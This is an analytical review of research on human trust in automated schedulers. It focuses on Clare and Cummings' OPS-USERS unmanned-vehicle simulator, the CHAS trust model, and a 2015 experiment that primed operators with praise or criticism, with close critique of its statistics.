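### Pictures before a perfect aid

In a 2008 experiment that Clare describes, Stephen Rice and his colleagues tried to change trust with pictures instead of information about the aid. They showed people positive or negative images of automation before a visual identification task. People who had seen the positive images then answered faster and more accurately with the help of an automated aid. Rice later ran a series of experiments on reliance under time pressure.

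Rice, Trafimow and colleagues (2008), in *Impact of the Contrast Effect on Trust Ratings and Behavior*, tested whether pleasant pictures simply put people in a better state for searching. Positive and negative images changed people's trust ratings, and their behaviour for an extended period, but had no effect on visual search when trust in automation was not involved. This supports the view that the images worked through trust. Of these experiments, this one is also the closest to the social-psychological priming that has often failed to replicate, so its result needs repeating more than most.

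The aid in the identification experiment was right every time, so any increase in acceptance could only improve the score. Let *r* be the share of cases in which a person accepts the aid's answer without regard to whether it is right, *p* the aid's accuracy and *h* the accuracy of the person alone. Then:

joint accuracy = *rp* + (1 − *r*)*h*

If people are right 80 per cent of the time when they decide for themselves and the aid is always right, raising acceptance of its advice from 50 to 80 per cent of cases raises joint accuracy from 90 to 96 per cent. If the aid is right only 70 per cent of the time, the same increase in acceptance lowers joint accuracy from 75 to 72 per cent. The experiment is good evidence that images can make people more likely to accept an aid's advice, but it provides no evidence that this helps when the aid makes mistakes.

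### Detecting targets and steering a planner

Most of these experiments gave people a single detection task in which each trial had a right answer. Mayer and colleagues added a second task, but their aids still only indicated whether an obstacle was present or whether a truck was full. Someone who doubts such an aid can usually tell at once, by looking, whether it was right. When there are only two possible answers, rejecting the aid's answer also means choosing the other one.

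Like Layton's airline pilots, an operator who doubts an automated scheduler has no such ready alternative. He must decide what to change and whether the change is worth the time it takes from his other work. Lower trust might lead him to improve a mediocre plan, but it might equally keep him adjusting a good one while messages and new targets wait. Clare raised the same objection to the earlier studies of framing and images before running the MIT experiment on priming. In that experiment, operators supervised several simulated vehicles at once with a scheduler that its designers knew was good but not optimal.

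## 2008 to 2013: a scheduling simulator and a model of initial trust

At MIT, Mary Cummings and her students used a simulator called OPS-USERS (Onboard Planning System for UVs Supporting Expeditionary Reconnaissance and Surveillance) to study operators who supervise several vehicles at once. One operator is in charge of four unmanned vehicles. A fixed-wing aircraft, a rotary-wing aircraft and a boat search an area for hidden, mobile targets, and an armed aircraft attacks the hostile ones. Missions lasted 20 minutes in the main experiments and 10 minutes in some others.

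The operator alone identifies each target the vehicles find as hostile, friendly or unknown, and approves every missile launch. He also reads and answers chat messages from a command centre, some of which change the rules of engagement during the mission.

The automated scheduler is the Consensus-Based Bundle Algorithm. It is decentralised and works like a market, in which the vehicles compare what each could contribute and settle the assignments among themselves. Because no central computer has to solve the whole problem, the algorithm is fast enough for a mission in which targets keep appearing. Clare describes its plans as "provably good, but suboptimal", meaning that their quality is mathematically guaranteed but better plans may exist. The vehicles also choose their search paths by a local method, which can leave remote parts of the map unsearched.

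The operator can intervene in four ways. He can create a search task by marking a place on the map for a vehicle to visit. He can replan by asking the scheduler for a new plan, which he then accepts or rejects. When the mission's priorities change, he can change the scheduler's objective function, the formula it uses to score plans. He can also try a "what-if" assignment, forcing a particular task into the plan to see what the plan would lose as a result.

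The operator cannot steer a vehicle himself or switch the scheduler off, so unlike Lee and Moray's milk-plant operators, he can act on his distrust only by intervening more often.

### What the scheduler achieves without help

To find out how well the vehicles would do if the operator never corrected the scheduler, the researchers used an "obedient human", who accepts every proposed plan, creates no search tasks and changes nothing, but still identifies targets, answers messages and approves launches. In a 20-minute mission run this way, the vehicles searched 56.2 per cent of the area. Clare reports a single such mission for this comparison, so we don't know how much the figure would vary between runs.

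The simulator divides the area into 4,150 equal cells and counts a cell as searched once a vehicle has passed through it. Vehicles enter new cells quickly at first. Later they spend more and more time over ground they have already covered, partly because targets move and old ground becomes worth another look. Clare represents this with a simple equation. Let *N* be the total number of cells, *U* the number still unsearched, *A* the speed at which the vehicles would search new ground on their own, and *H* the amount the operator adds to that speed. If the chance that the next cell is new equals *U*/*N*, then:

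d*U*/d*t* = −(*A* + *H*) × *U*/*N*

When *A* and *H* are constant, the solution is:

coverage = 1 − exp(−(*A* + *H*)*t*/*N*)

For the obedient human, *H* is zero, and Clare found that a speed of 2.9 cells per second fitted the data. After 1,200 seconds this gives coverage of 1 − exp(−2.9 × 1,200/4,150), or about 57 per cent, close to the measured 56.2. The best operators reached 76.6 per cent in the same time, which would require adding a constant 2.1 cells per second or so. Without that help, the vehicles would need almost 35 minutes to cover as much.

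In this equation, final coverage depends on the operator's total contribution over the mission, regardless of when it comes. An operator who adds 2.1 cells per second for only ten of the 20 minutes ends with about 68 per cent coverage. Someone who takes ten minutes to realise that the scheduler needs help therefore loses about half of the possible improvement, and can recover it only by adding more than 2.1 cells per second afterwards.

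### Sixty missions with an adjustable scheduler

Clare's model used data from an experiment that mainly tested whether operators benefit from being able to change the scheduler's objectives, with trust not the primary subject. Clare, Cummings and colleagues described the experiment in 2012 in *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*. Thirty people each completed two 20-minute missions with ten hidden targets. They could choose either one objective at a time or any combination of equally weighted objectives.

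Operators rated their own performance and confidence highest when they could combine objectives. They also had better situational awareness and more spare mental capacity, and changed the objectives less often. But Clare and colleagues found no significant difference in mission performance. So a change can make operators more confident in their work with a scheduler without much affecting the joint result.

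Performance differed a great deal between missions. Clare sorted the 60 missions by area covered and compared the best group with the worst.

| | Low coverage | All missions | High coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missions | 26 | 60 | 11 |
| Average area covered | 53.2% | 61.7% | 76.6% |
| Search tasks created per two minutes | 2.4 | 2.9 | 4.4 |
| Seconds spent on each replan | 7.7 | 6.5 | 4.5 |
| Cells per second the operator added (fitted) | −0.5 | 0.7 | 2.0 |

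On average, operators raised coverage by 5.5 percentage points over the obedient human's result. In the low-coverage group, which made up more than two fifths of the missions, the vehicles covered slightly less than with the obedient human. Operators in the high-coverage group created more search tasks and replanned more often, but were not significantly busier, because they spent less time on each plan.

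The high-coverage group was also less satisfied with the scheduler's plans. Operators rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 after each mission, and nobody gave a 5. Across all missions, operators tended to create search tasks at a higher rate when they were less satisfied (a correlation of −0.394). Clare had no direct ratings of trust, so he used satisfaction as a substitute and concluded that operators who trusted the scheduler less may have intervened more.

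Causation could also run the other way. The scheduler leaves some tasks out of its plan when the vehicles have too much to do, so an operator who creates many search tasks will see more of them left out and may end the mission dissatisfied as a result. Ratings collected at the end cannot separate these explanations. Even if Clare's reading is right, satisfaction accounts for only about 16 per cent of the variation in the rate of creating search tasks. That rate had a correlation of 0.446 with coverage. If satisfaction affected coverage only through that rate, the two would have a correlation of about −0.18, so a change in trust should have a modest effect on coverage.

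The 60 missions also came from only 30 people, so they are weaker evidence than 60 missions by different people would be. Clare compared the groups as though a different person had carried out each mission.

The high-coverage group did not find significantly more targets than the low-coverage group. When Clare sorted the missions by targets found, operators in the best and worst groups did not differ significantly in how often they created search tasks or replanned. He chose to model coverage because it changes continuously, operators can see it on the map, and earlier work had shown that people can improve it. His conclusions about the best level of trust therefore apply only to covering ground.

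### How often to prompt a new plan

In an experiment published in 2010, Cummings, Clare and Hart tested how often the simulator should prompt operators to consider a new plan during ten-minute missions. In Clare's summary of this and a later experiment, performance was best with a prompt every 30 to 45 seconds. Operators who intervened too little left the scheduler's weaknesses uncorrected, while very frequent replanning raised workload and could make performance worse.

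In a harder version, 31 other operators had twice as many targets to find, vehicles that moved five times as fast and 71 per cent more chat messages. Each flew one mission with prompts every 30 seconds and one with prompts every 45. Average utilization, or busy time, stayed above 70 per cent for almost the whole mission with the 30-second prompts, but was above that level only briefly at the start with the 45-second prompts. The vehicles covered about the same area in both conditions.

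Clare took this as support for the idea that interventions lose their value when the operator is overloaded. The result fits that idea but shows only that extra replanning brought no measurable gain, which could have other causes. The 70 per cent limit comes from earlier studies of supervisory control, published between 1978 and 2009.

### From perceived performance to trust

In his 2013 doctoral thesis, Clare combined these findings in the Collaborative Human-Automation Scheduling (CHAS) model. CHAS is a system dynamics model, a set of equations in which quantities such as trust and workload rise and fall in response to one another. A computer recalculates these quantities for every eighth of a second of simulated mission time. Clare fitted the values below to the average of the 60 missions.

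The simulated operator first perceives how fast the vehicles are covering new ground. He notices changes after an average delay of 150 seconds and misses brief ups and downs. He then compares this perceived speed with the speed he expects. His expectation starts at 9.8 cells per second and moves towards what he perceives, with a time constant of 190 seconds, so an operator whose vehicles perform badly for long enough will come to regard that as normal.

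The difference between the two is the perceived performance gap:

gap = (expected performance − perceived performance) / expected performance

Clare assumed that the operator's estimate of the automation's capability, on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent, falls along an S-shaped curve as the gap grows. The estimate is about 83 per cent with no gap, 50 per cent with a gap of 13 per cent, and about 12 per cent with a gap of 30 per cent. Trust then moves gradually towards this estimate.

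For example, the average operator starts a simulated mission with trust of 88 per cent and intervenes so little that the vehicles cover about 2.2 cells per second in the first minute. He expects 9.8, a shortfall of 78 per cent, so he judges the automation's capability to be close to zero. His trust starts to fall, but because of inertia it drops by only about 12 points in that minute.

### From trust to coverage and workload

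Trust determines how many search tasks the operator creates, between 1.9 and eight every two minutes. This relationship is also an S-shaped curve, steepest at 25 per cent trust. Each search task leads to 1.1 replans on average. Clare left the other two interventions out of the final model because the best and worst missions had not differed significantly in how often operators used them.

Another curve converts the number of search tasks per two minutes into human value added, the *H* in the coverage equation. *H* ranges from −1 to 2 cells per second and crosses zero at about 2.5 tasks. Tasks beyond about four add very little.

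Workload can then reduce this contribution. Creating a search task takes 2.8 seconds and each replan takes 6.5. Identifying targets, approving launches and answering messages take up 30 per cent of the operator's time at the start, a share that falls steadily to 6 per cent by the end. The model adds these together to give utilization. The operator's interventions keep their full value up to 70 per cent utilization. They keep 70 per cent of it at 80 per cent utilization, 10 per cent at 90 per cent, and none at 100 per cent.

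Putting different levels of trust into Clare's equations gives the following values for the start of a mission.

| Trust | Search tasks per two minutes | Utilization | Cells per second added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.3 | 90% | 0.2 |
| 25% | 5.0 | 71% | 1.9 |
| 40% | 3.3 | 57% | 1.3 |
| 50% | 2.6 | 52% | 0.1 |
| 80% | 2.0 | 46% | −0.7 |

An operator with no trust in the scheduler creates the most search tasks but is too busy to achieve much with them. The problem is worst early in the mission, when most targets and messages arrive. At five search tasks every two minutes, the operator is busy 71 per cent of the time at the start of the mission and 47 per cent at the end.

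The effect of a change in trust also depends on how much the operator trusted the system to begin with. A fall from 80 to 60 per cent leads him to create only about 0.25 more search tasks in two minutes, while a fall from 40 to 20 per cent leads him to create more than two extra. A message that made a very trusting operator slightly more doubtful would therefore have almost no immediate effect on his behaviour.

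The steps form a loop. More search tasks improve performance, which closes the gap, restores trust and so reduces the number of search tasks. When the operator is overloaded, his interventions achieve less, so the gap widens, his trust falls and he intervenes still more often.

The model probably overstates the harm of complete trust, because its curve for value added has a flaw. The obedient human, who never questions a plan, creates no search tasks and by definition adds nothing, so *H* is zero. Yet in the model an operator who creates very few search tasks slows the search by up to one cell per second. If an operator's trust stayed at 80 per cent or more throughout, the vehicles would cover only about 47 per cent of the area, some nine points less than with the obedient human. Clare drew the negative part of the curve from the low-coverage missions, whose operators did worse than the scheduler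 alone. They may have made its plans or objectives worse, which has little to do with trusting it too much.

### How well the model fits

The simulated coverage explained more than 97 per cent of the variation over time in measured coverage in the low group, the high group and all missions together. This is less impressive than it sounds, because coverage can only rise during a mission and rises more slowly as new ground runs out, so almost any curve of that shape will fit. The coverage equation alone, with a constant speed and no trust term, explained over 99 per cent of the variation in the obedient human's mission.

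A better test is whether the model reproduces what operators did. With all missions included, it explained 40 per cent of the variation over time in the rate at which operators created search tasks. The figure was 35 per cent in the high group and 1 per cent in the low group. The model explained 4 per cent or less of the variation in replanning. It reproduced the difference in activity between the two groups, but Clare had fitted it to each group separately, with different starting values for trust and expectations.

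Clare also fitted a version of the model to the experiment with fast vehicles, where it correctly gave similar coverage for the 30-second and 45-second prompts. He considered this evidence for the overload part of the model. But in that version the vehicles search 30 cells per second on their own, and the operator can add at most two cells per second or subtract at most one. After ten minutes, these limits allow the operator to change coverage by only about half a percentage point, so the simulated results would have been nearly equal with or without overload.

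A third set of data came from a different simulator, in which teams of two supervised 24 search-and-rescue robots and marked the victims they saw through the cameras. The robots searched by themselves, but operators could steer any of them by hand. Operators steered more in later trials, and many said afterwards that the automation could not be trusted because robots went back to places they had already explored. Practice over the three trials could also explain the increase in steering. The operators who steered least found the fewest victims, while those who steered most did no better than the middle group. This supports Clare's assumption that intervention helps up to a point.

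### A wrong start in a short mission

None of these experiments included ratings of trust during the mission. Clare found the starting level of trust and its time constant with a computer search that tried different values until the simulated actions, workload and coverage resembled the real ones.

| Fitted value | Low coverage | All missions | High coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial trust | 91% | 88% | 26% |
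| Time constant of trust | 445 seconds | 410 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Initial expected speed, in cells per second | 4.0 | 9.8 | 6.25 |

On these figures, the best operators started sceptical and could change their minds within about a minute, while the others started with nearly complete trust and took several minutes to lose it. Clare's main hypothesis was that coverage would improve if operators started at the right level of trust or reached it sooner.

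The effect of a slow adjustment follows from the equation for trust inertia. If the operator's judgement of the scheduler stays fixed at *C*, his trust at time *t* is:

*T*(*t*) = *C* + (*T*₀ − *C*) × exp(−*t*/τ)

where *T*₀ is his initial trust and τ the time constant. With τ at ten minutes, as in the earlier illustration, trust that starts at 80 when the scheduler warrants 40 will be about 55 after ten minutes and 45 after 20, when the mission ends. It stays above 50 for almost 14 minutes, and in Clare's model an operator with that much trust adds next to nothing. With the fitted constant of 410 seconds, or just under seven minutes, trust still takes nine and a half minutes to fall to 50.

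We can roughly estimate the lost coverage by combining this with the curves for search tasks and value added. With the 410-second constant, an operator whose trust falls from 80 towards 40 ends the mission with about 59 per cent coverage, while one whose trust is 40 from the beginning reaches 70 per cent. If we correct the flaw in the model by counting negative contributions as zero, the first figure rises only to 61 per cent. In the full model, the operator's judgement of the scheduler also changes during the mission, and Clare found in a sensitivity analysis that initial trust then has a weak to moderate effect on coverage.

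The fitted values are uncertain. The average operator's initial expectation of 9.8 cells per second is higher than that of either the low or the high group. The 23 missions that belonged to neither group could explain this, but it may also be that quite different combinations of values fit the data about equally well. When Clare fitted the model to each mission separately, the time constant of trust ranged from one second to 1,200, the full length of a mission. The difference between 60 and 445 seconds is therefore weak evidence that good operators adjust their trust faster. They may have created more search tasks for some other reason, such as being quicker with the controls, which the model could represent only as low or fast-changing trust.

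### The best initial trust for an imperfect scheduler

Clare ran the model with every level of initial trust from 0 to 100 per cent. Final coverage was highest when initial trust was between about 25 and 50 per cent. Operators in that range intervened an average of 3.5 to 5.5 times every two minutes. Operators with less trust intervened so often that their utilization rose above 70 per cent and their work was no longer effective. Those with more trust did not correct the scheduler's shortcomings. Initial trust of 50 per cent does better over a whole mission than in the table of starting values because trust falls once the operator sees the search going more slowly than expected.

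Clare said that 25 to 50 per cent trust has no practical meaning. The scale is internal to the model, and he matched it to the data by dividing satisfaction ratings by five. An operator who rates their trust at two out of five is not necessarily at 40 per cent on this scale. The intervention rate is more useful to a designer because the simulator can count interventions. Clare said this rate agreed with the experiments on prompting, although the two ranges, 3.5 to 5.5 and 2.7 to 4, overlap only partly.

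The best number of search tasks also depends on the operator. Clare repeated the simulation for operators who become overloaded at 50 per cent utilization and for those who can work effectively up to 90 per cent. The first group did best at about 4.5 search tasks per two minutes, while the second could use up to six. The difference in coverage was small because most of the gain comes from the first four or so tasks.

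Clare also used the model to find what initial trust would keep half of all operators from ever exceeding 70 per cent utilization during a mission. The result was 80 to 100 per cent, because very trusting operators have little to do. A designer who raised trust to that level to avoid overload would, according to the same model, reduce coverage.

The optimum depends above all on people being able to improve the scheduler's plans. If those plans were the best possible, no search task could add to coverage, *H* could never be greater than zero, and the obedient human would be the ideal operator. Any doubt about the scheduler would only waste time. Low trust is useful in OPS-USERS because the vehicles' search method neglects remote areas and the operator can see those areas on the map.

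With some other kinds of automation, an operator's interventions can do direct harm. Some groups of robots that coordinate among themselves need time to settle after each command, and they can't work properly if the operator keeps sending new commands. When Clare changed the model to represent such a system, coverage dropped sharply for operators who began with less than 50 per cent trust, while those with high trust did as well as before.

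The model thus predicted that operators who began a mission with less trust would cover more ground, as long as their doubts did not overload them. To test this on new operators using the same scheduler, Clare had to change their trust before the mission and measure whether coverage changed too.

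## 2013 to 2015: priming the operators of simulated unmanned vehicles

Clare recruited 48 people at MIT, nearly all students, and had two thirds of them read earlier users' comments about the scheduler before first using it. Each person then ran two 20-minute missions in OPS-USERS, with ten hidden targets in each. Participants earned $10 an hour, and the best performer won a $100 gift card. Clare, Cummings and Repenning published the findings on trust in 2015 in *Influencing Trust for Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*.

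### Praise, criticism or no comment

Participants began with a slide tutorial. Sixteen then read a passage praising the scheduler, 16 read one criticising it, and a control group of 16 read neither. Each passage consisted of one statistic and six comments that participants in an earlier experiment had written about the same scheduler.

According to the praise passage, 87 per cent of earlier users had found the scheduler fast enough for the mission. One user called the system "easy to use and intuitive to work with", and another wanted to know where to get one. According to the critical passage, 53 per cent had disagreed with the scheduler's plans and wanted to assign tasks by hand. One user complained that it left tasks unassigned while vehicles seemed idle. Another wrote, "I felt like I had to trick it into doing things."

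The praise was mostly about speed and ease of use and the criticism was mostly about the plans, so one person could agree with both. The comments also described how earlier users had behaved. One user quoted in the praise passage wrote, "I usually just accepted the plan created by the automated scheduler." A reader could do the same without trusting the scheduler any more than before, or could take the remark about tricking it as a tip.

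Participants then practised for 15 minutes and rated their trust in the scheduler from 1 to 7. Every two minutes during the missions, they used a small window to rate their trust, how well the system was performing and how well they expected it to perform. At the end they completed the 12-item trust questionnaire by Jian, Bisantz and Drury. Clare had built his model without any direct ratings of trust, so this was the first chance to compare its assumptions with what operators reported.

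He also tried to influence participants during the missions, using a plot of the area covered so far. A blue line showed their own coverage, and participants were told in training that a red line showed the average for previous users. The red line ended at 53.2 per cent coverage for half of the participants and at 76.6 per cent for the other half. These figures were actually the averages of the worst and best groups of earlier missions. In one of each participant's two missions, the blue line was also delayed by 120 seconds.

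### What the model predicted

To make a prediction, Clare assumed that the passages would change readers' initial trust by the same percentages by which the commenters' satisfaction with the scheduler's plans had differed from the average for all users. The six who wrote the praise had given an average rating of 3.16 out of 5, which was 12 per cent above that average. The six critics had given an average of 2.16, which was 23 per cent below it.

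With these values, the model predicted coverage of 68.6 per cent after criticism, 62.7 per cent with no passage and 60.3 per cent after praise.

Reading a dissatisfied user's comment might not make someone as dissatisfied as its author. If the predictions failed, the passages might have changed trust too little, or trust might affect coverage less than the model assumed. The ratings help separate these explanations.

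| | Criticism | No passage | Praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted coverage | 68.6% | 62.7% | 60.3% |
| Actual coverage | 62.9% | 63.7% | 62.4% |
| Trust before the missions (1 to 7) | 5.13 | 5.44 | 6.19 |
| Average trust during the missions (1 to 7) | 4.46 | 4.82 | 5.54 |
| Trust questionnaire at the end (−28 to 44) | 9.3 | 14.1 | 15.3 |
| Utilization | 47.8% | 46.7% | 44.8% |
| Seconds to answer a message, fifth minute | 19.8 | 13.9 | 12.3 |
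| Seconds to answer a message, eleventh minute | 26.9 | 27.4 | 18.4 |

### Praise raised trust, but coverage stayed the same

Before the missions, people who had read the praise rated their trust 13.8 per cent higher than the control group. They had already practised with the scheduler for 15 minutes, so the effect lasted through some direct experience. Reading criticism did not significantly lower trust. Clare suggested that he might have chosen the wrong quotations, or that people will trust automation more because of what others say but trust it less only after working with it themselves.

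The passages made no detectable difference to coverage (p = 0.984). Coverage varied a good deal between missions, so the experiment could have missed a small effect. But a rough calculation from the averages and their spread suggests that criticism had an advantage over praise of at most about seven points, less than the 8.3 points the model had predicted.

Trust in the criticism group was only about 6 per cent lower than in the control group, whereas Clare had assumed a fall of 23 per cent. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how a large fall in trust would affect coverage. Praise raised trust by about as much as he had assumed, so the praise group is a fairer test of the model. The predicted loss was 2.4 points and the observed loss was 1.3, which is too small to distinguish from zero with groups of 16.

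Ratings during the missions suggest that the effects of priming lasted quite well. Before the missions, the praise group's trust was 1.06 points higher than the criticism group's, and the gap averaged 1.08 over both missions. Clare concluded that the effects do not last, because the three groups' scores on the final questionnaire did not differ significantly (p = 0.371). But that questionnaire asked different questions, and individual scores on it varied so widely that the true gap between the praise and criticism groups could have been anywhere from about −4 to 16 points. Trust may have converged by the end, but the questionnaire is weak evidence that it did.

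The ratings supported some of the model's other assumptions. Participants generally thought the system performed worse than it should, by about 10 per cent towards the end of a mission, and their trust fell as the mission went on. In the model, a larger shortfall causes lower trust. Yet the praise group perceived the largest average shortfall and had the highest trust, probably because the praise had raised both their expectations and their trust. The differences in shortfall between groups could be due to chance.

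When participants described their trust in their own words, 42 per cent said it had fallen, 17 per cent said it had risen, and 21 per cent reported both. Several had lost trust when the scheduler left out a task or sent a vehicle along a path they did not expect. One found it easier to "just trust" the scheduler when a lot was happening. Like the overloaded participants in Daly's experiment, this person may have relied on the scheduler because of pressure more than because their opinion of it had changed.

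### Attacks on the wrong targets

However, operators who had read the criticism destroyed targets by mistake more often. These targets were either friendly or not yet open to attack under the rules. Such mistakes occurred in 14 of the 96 missions, and 11 of those 14 missions belonged to operators who had read the criticism. That was about one in three of their missions, compared with one in 20 for everyone else.

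Clare counted missions rather than people, and some people may have made the mistake in both of their missions. The 11 missions in the criticism group could have come from as few as six people, and the three in the rest of the sample from three people. Even then, chance would produce such an uneven split less than 5 per cent of the time. This is one of five performance measures that Clare tested, so the result needs repeating, but it is stronger than any evidence in the experiment that criticism helped.

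The cause of the mistakes is less clear. Operators approved every attack themselves, so the scheduler could not have made these errors. Clare thought it most likely that the criticism group had less attention to spare and missed or misread the rules. That group took 61 per cent longer than the praise group to answer a message in the fifth minute, when the command centre repeated the ban on attacks, and 46 per cent longer in the eleventh minute.

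But the control group was just as slow in the eleventh minute, so that gap looks like a benefit of praise. The groups did not differ significantly in how quickly they answered a third message, in the seventeenth minute. The people who had read the criticism were not significantly busier, and they did not rate their workload higher. Their average utilization of 48 per cent was far below the 70 per cent at which the model's operators begin to lose effectiveness. The case for overload therefore depends largely on one message. People who were puzzling over the scheduler's plans could still have been more distracted than their utilization indicates.

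Clare considered two other explanations: that frustration with the scheduler led people to break the rules, or that low expectations led them to try less hard. He thought both less likely, partly because obeying the rules counted towards the prize. The criticism group rated the system's performance lower than the praise group did, although the vehicles covered the same amount of ground in both groups. Clare thought this showed that the criticism group had noticed their mistakes, but the passage itself may have influenced their ratings.

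### A red line that few could reach

The high red line was supposed to raise people's expectations and so make them intervene more. The model predicted that coverage would rise from 62.7 to 67.5 per cent. Actual coverage was 62.8 per cent with the low line and 63.2 per cent with the high one. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much they trusted the scheduler or how often they intervened.

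Expectations changed in the wrong direction, with people who saw the high line rating the system's expected performance at 5.36 out of 7 on average and those who saw the low line rating it at 5.73. After the missions, the high-line group's confidence in their own performance was 30 per cent lower. In their written comments, 79 per cent of them described pressure or frustration, compared with 13 per cent of the low-line group.

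Hardly anyone in this group could reach the red line. If coverage followed a bell curve, only about one mission in 20 would have ended above 76.6 per cent. In the other group, about 17 in 20 would have ended above 53.2 per cent. Because the training had described the line as an average, people who kept falling short of it had good reason to think they were doing badly.

They also had limited means of catching up, since they could not steer the vehicles. One participant complained that much of the result was out of their control and that they "just had to sit and watch". Another stopped using the plot because their coverage was always below the line. Some people did try to intervene more, which is the only response to a shortfall that Clare's model includes. The model cannot represent an operator who becomes discouraged or decides that the target is impossible.

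The low line affected people's priorities too. One participant admitted they had probably "slacked off". Another saw that coverage was above average and turned to tracking targets. Late in the mission, the high-line group answered a message and carried out a requested search faster than the others. Clare suggested that they were concentrating harder or had turned to the messages because the search was going badly.

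More of the frequent gamers happened to be in the low-line group. Gamers generally gave higher ratings for both performance and expectations, so this imbalance may explain some of the difference in ratings. It is unlikely to explain the written comments, since many participants blamed the line for how they felt.

The delay in the blue line was meant to slow people's recognition of poor coverage, and the model predicted that it would reduce coverage from 66.1 to 63.1 per cent. Instead, average coverage was higher with the delay (65.1 per cent) than without it (60.8 per cent). Clare found no significant effect (p = 0.486) in a test that also adjusted for participants' scores on a questionnaire about how they learn. In a simple comparison, though, the difference is about two and a half times its standard error, so it may well be real.

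Tracking, by contrast, was worse with the delay. Operators kept track of the targets they had found for 85.8 per cent of the time, compared with 90.0 per cent without it. Without the delay, they may have switched from searching to tracking sooner because they could see that coverage was going well. Even with the delay, they could see some of their progress, because shading on the map marked the places they had recently searched. They also correctly relabelled fewer of the unknown targets after receiving intelligence about them, 53 per cent with the delay and 71 per cent without it. Clare could not explain this difference.

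### The result for frequent gamers

Clare then looked separately at the 18 participants who played computer or video games at least once a week, because gamers were spread unevenly between the red lines and people who played more often had lower utilization. They worked faster with the interface and spent less time on each new plan.

Of these 18 gamers, five had read the criticism, six had read the praise and seven had read nothing. The vehicles covered 66.0 per cent of the area for gamers who had read the criticism and 59.6 per cent for those who had read the praise. The 10 per cent improvement that Clare, Cummings and Repenning report comes from this 6.4-point gap between criticism and praise. Neither group's coverage differed significantly from that of gamers who had read nothing.

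The two groups' behaviour also differed as the model predicted. Gamers who had read the criticism replanned more often, created more search tasks and tended to spend less time on each plan, without being significantly busier. Clare noted that the best operators in the earlier experiment had worked in almost exactly the same way.

He concluded that gamers are prone to over-trust automation. He wrote that gamers who had read praise trusted an imperfect scheduler too much and left it alone, while criticism brought trust closer to the right level. Across all participants, people who played more often reported slightly higher trust during the missions (a correlation of 0.216). Gamers started with more trust than the others and ended with about the same.

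Clare also suggested that people who play action games have learned to control characters and vehicles and to manipulate automated ones, and that the criticism might have reminded them of this habit. People who seldom played would have had no such habit to recall.

### Eleven people and a comparison made afterwards

The gap in coverage among gamers was not statistically significant by the usual standard (*p* = 0.086). Even this figure makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because Clare treated the 22 missions as though 22 different people had carried them out. There were 11 people, who did two missions each, and someone who is quick with the controls in one mission will probably be quick in the other. If we count people instead of missions, *p* rises to between about 0.12 and 0.26, depending on how similar each person's two missions were.

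The same problem affects the tests of behaviour. The difference in replanning had a *p* of 0.015 when Clare counted missions, but it would be between about 0.03 and 0.09 if she had counted people instead. Among gamers who saw the low red line, the difference in coverage was significant (*p* = 0.046), but each group had only four people.

Clare had not planned to divide participants by gaming. He examined gaming alongside age, sex, sleep, television and several other characteristics, and a researcher who checks enough subgroups will often find one in which a treatment seems to work. He also had to choose how often someone must play to count as a gamer, and a different cut-off would have moved people between groups. With five or six people in each group, one person could change the result considerably.

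Coverage hardly differed between the groups overall, so if criticism benefited gamers, the difference among non-gamers must run the other way. The averages imply coverage of about 61.5 per cent for non-gamers who had read the criticism and 64.1 per cent for those who had read the praise. If the gamers' 6.4-point difference is a real effect, criticism may also have lowered coverage among non-gamers by two or three points. A simpler explanation is that both differences are largely chance. Clare tested coverage separately in gamers and non-gamers, which does not establish that the passages affected them differently.

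### Whether the gamers' trust changed their behaviour

Criticism can work by correcting over-trust only if it lowers trust. Gamers who had read the criticism did not report significantly less trust than those who had read nothing, either before or during the missions. The Psychologist's *In search of the optimum level of trust between human and machine* (2015), a summary for general readers, described the gamers who had read criticism as starting with a much more sceptical view, but Clare's percentages imply that their trust before the missions was slightly higher than that of the gamers who had read nothing.

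The next table compares gamers' trust with their activity, measured in mouse clicks. Trust is scaled so that the level among gamers who had read nothing equals 100.

| Frequent gamers | Criticism | No passage | Praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| Trust before the missions (no passage = 100) | 103 | 100 | 123 |
| Average trust during the missions (no passage = 100) | 92 | 100 | 124 |
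| Average mouse clicks per mission | 381 | 299 | 277 |

Praise raised trust by almost a quarter but reduced clicking by only 7 per cent. After criticism, trust was 8 per cent lower during the missions, yet gamers clicked 27 per cent more. If the passages had worked mainly through trust, the larger change in trust should have produced the larger change in behaviour. The model allows equal changes in trust to have different effects, but the gamers may also have acted directly on what they had read. Someone who reads that an earlier user had to trick the scheduler into doing things has a reason to start adding tasks, however they rate their trust in it.

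These figures come from very few people, and Clare counted clicks only as an afterthought. His analysis still found that the passages affected gamers' clicking differently than other participants' (p = 0.019), although he again treated missions as separate cases.

The experiment also had no independent measure of how much trust the scheduler deserved. Clare inferred over-trust from the lower coverage of gamers who had read praise. If gamers in general over-trusted the scheduler and this hurt their performance, they should have covered less ground than other people. But coverage had almost no correlation with how often people played (0.008), and gamers were somewhat better at keeping track of targets. Their speed may have made up for excessive trust, or their trust may not have been excessive.

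Clare's comparison of non-gamers is another problem for the over-trust account. Fifteen began with high trust and four with low trust. The two groups did not differ significantly in coverage, search tasks or replanning, although the high-trust group was less busy. With only four people in the low-trust group, the comparison cannot rule out a moderate effect, but it does not support the idea that lower trust leads operators to do more.

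### Evidence on the other side

Before the experiment, Clare predicted that people who read criticism would cover more ground than those who read praise, which makes the gamers' result more convincing than an unexpected pattern would be. The predicted gap of 8.3 points was fairly close to the 6.4 he found. Clare emphasised that all the predictions were within one standard error of the gamers' results.

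However, the prediction was about operators in general, and it failed for them. It also assumed a fall in trust that gamers did not report. With so few gamers, the standard errors are large enough that the results fit many predictions. If we had predicted 62.7 per cent for everyone, whatever they read, the results for praise and criticism would each have been about 1.2 standard errors from that figure.

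Clare also compared the trust of the best and worst performers, including both gamers and non-gamers. He sorted the 96 missions by coverage and compared a high group of 17, which averaged 75.6 per cent, with a low group of 15, which averaged 49.6 per cent. Operators in the high group started with less trust than those in the low group, but their trust stayed at about the same level, while the low group's fell as the mission went on. The difference in how trust changed was statistically significant (p = 0.006).

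These direct ratings match what the model assumes about good and bad operators. Clare concluded that the poor performers had recognised the scheduler's limits too late. But the search may have gone badly for other reasons, such as slowness with the controls, and seeing this may have lowered their trust. The difference at the start is harder to explain this way, though skilled people may have noticed the scheduler's faults during practice.

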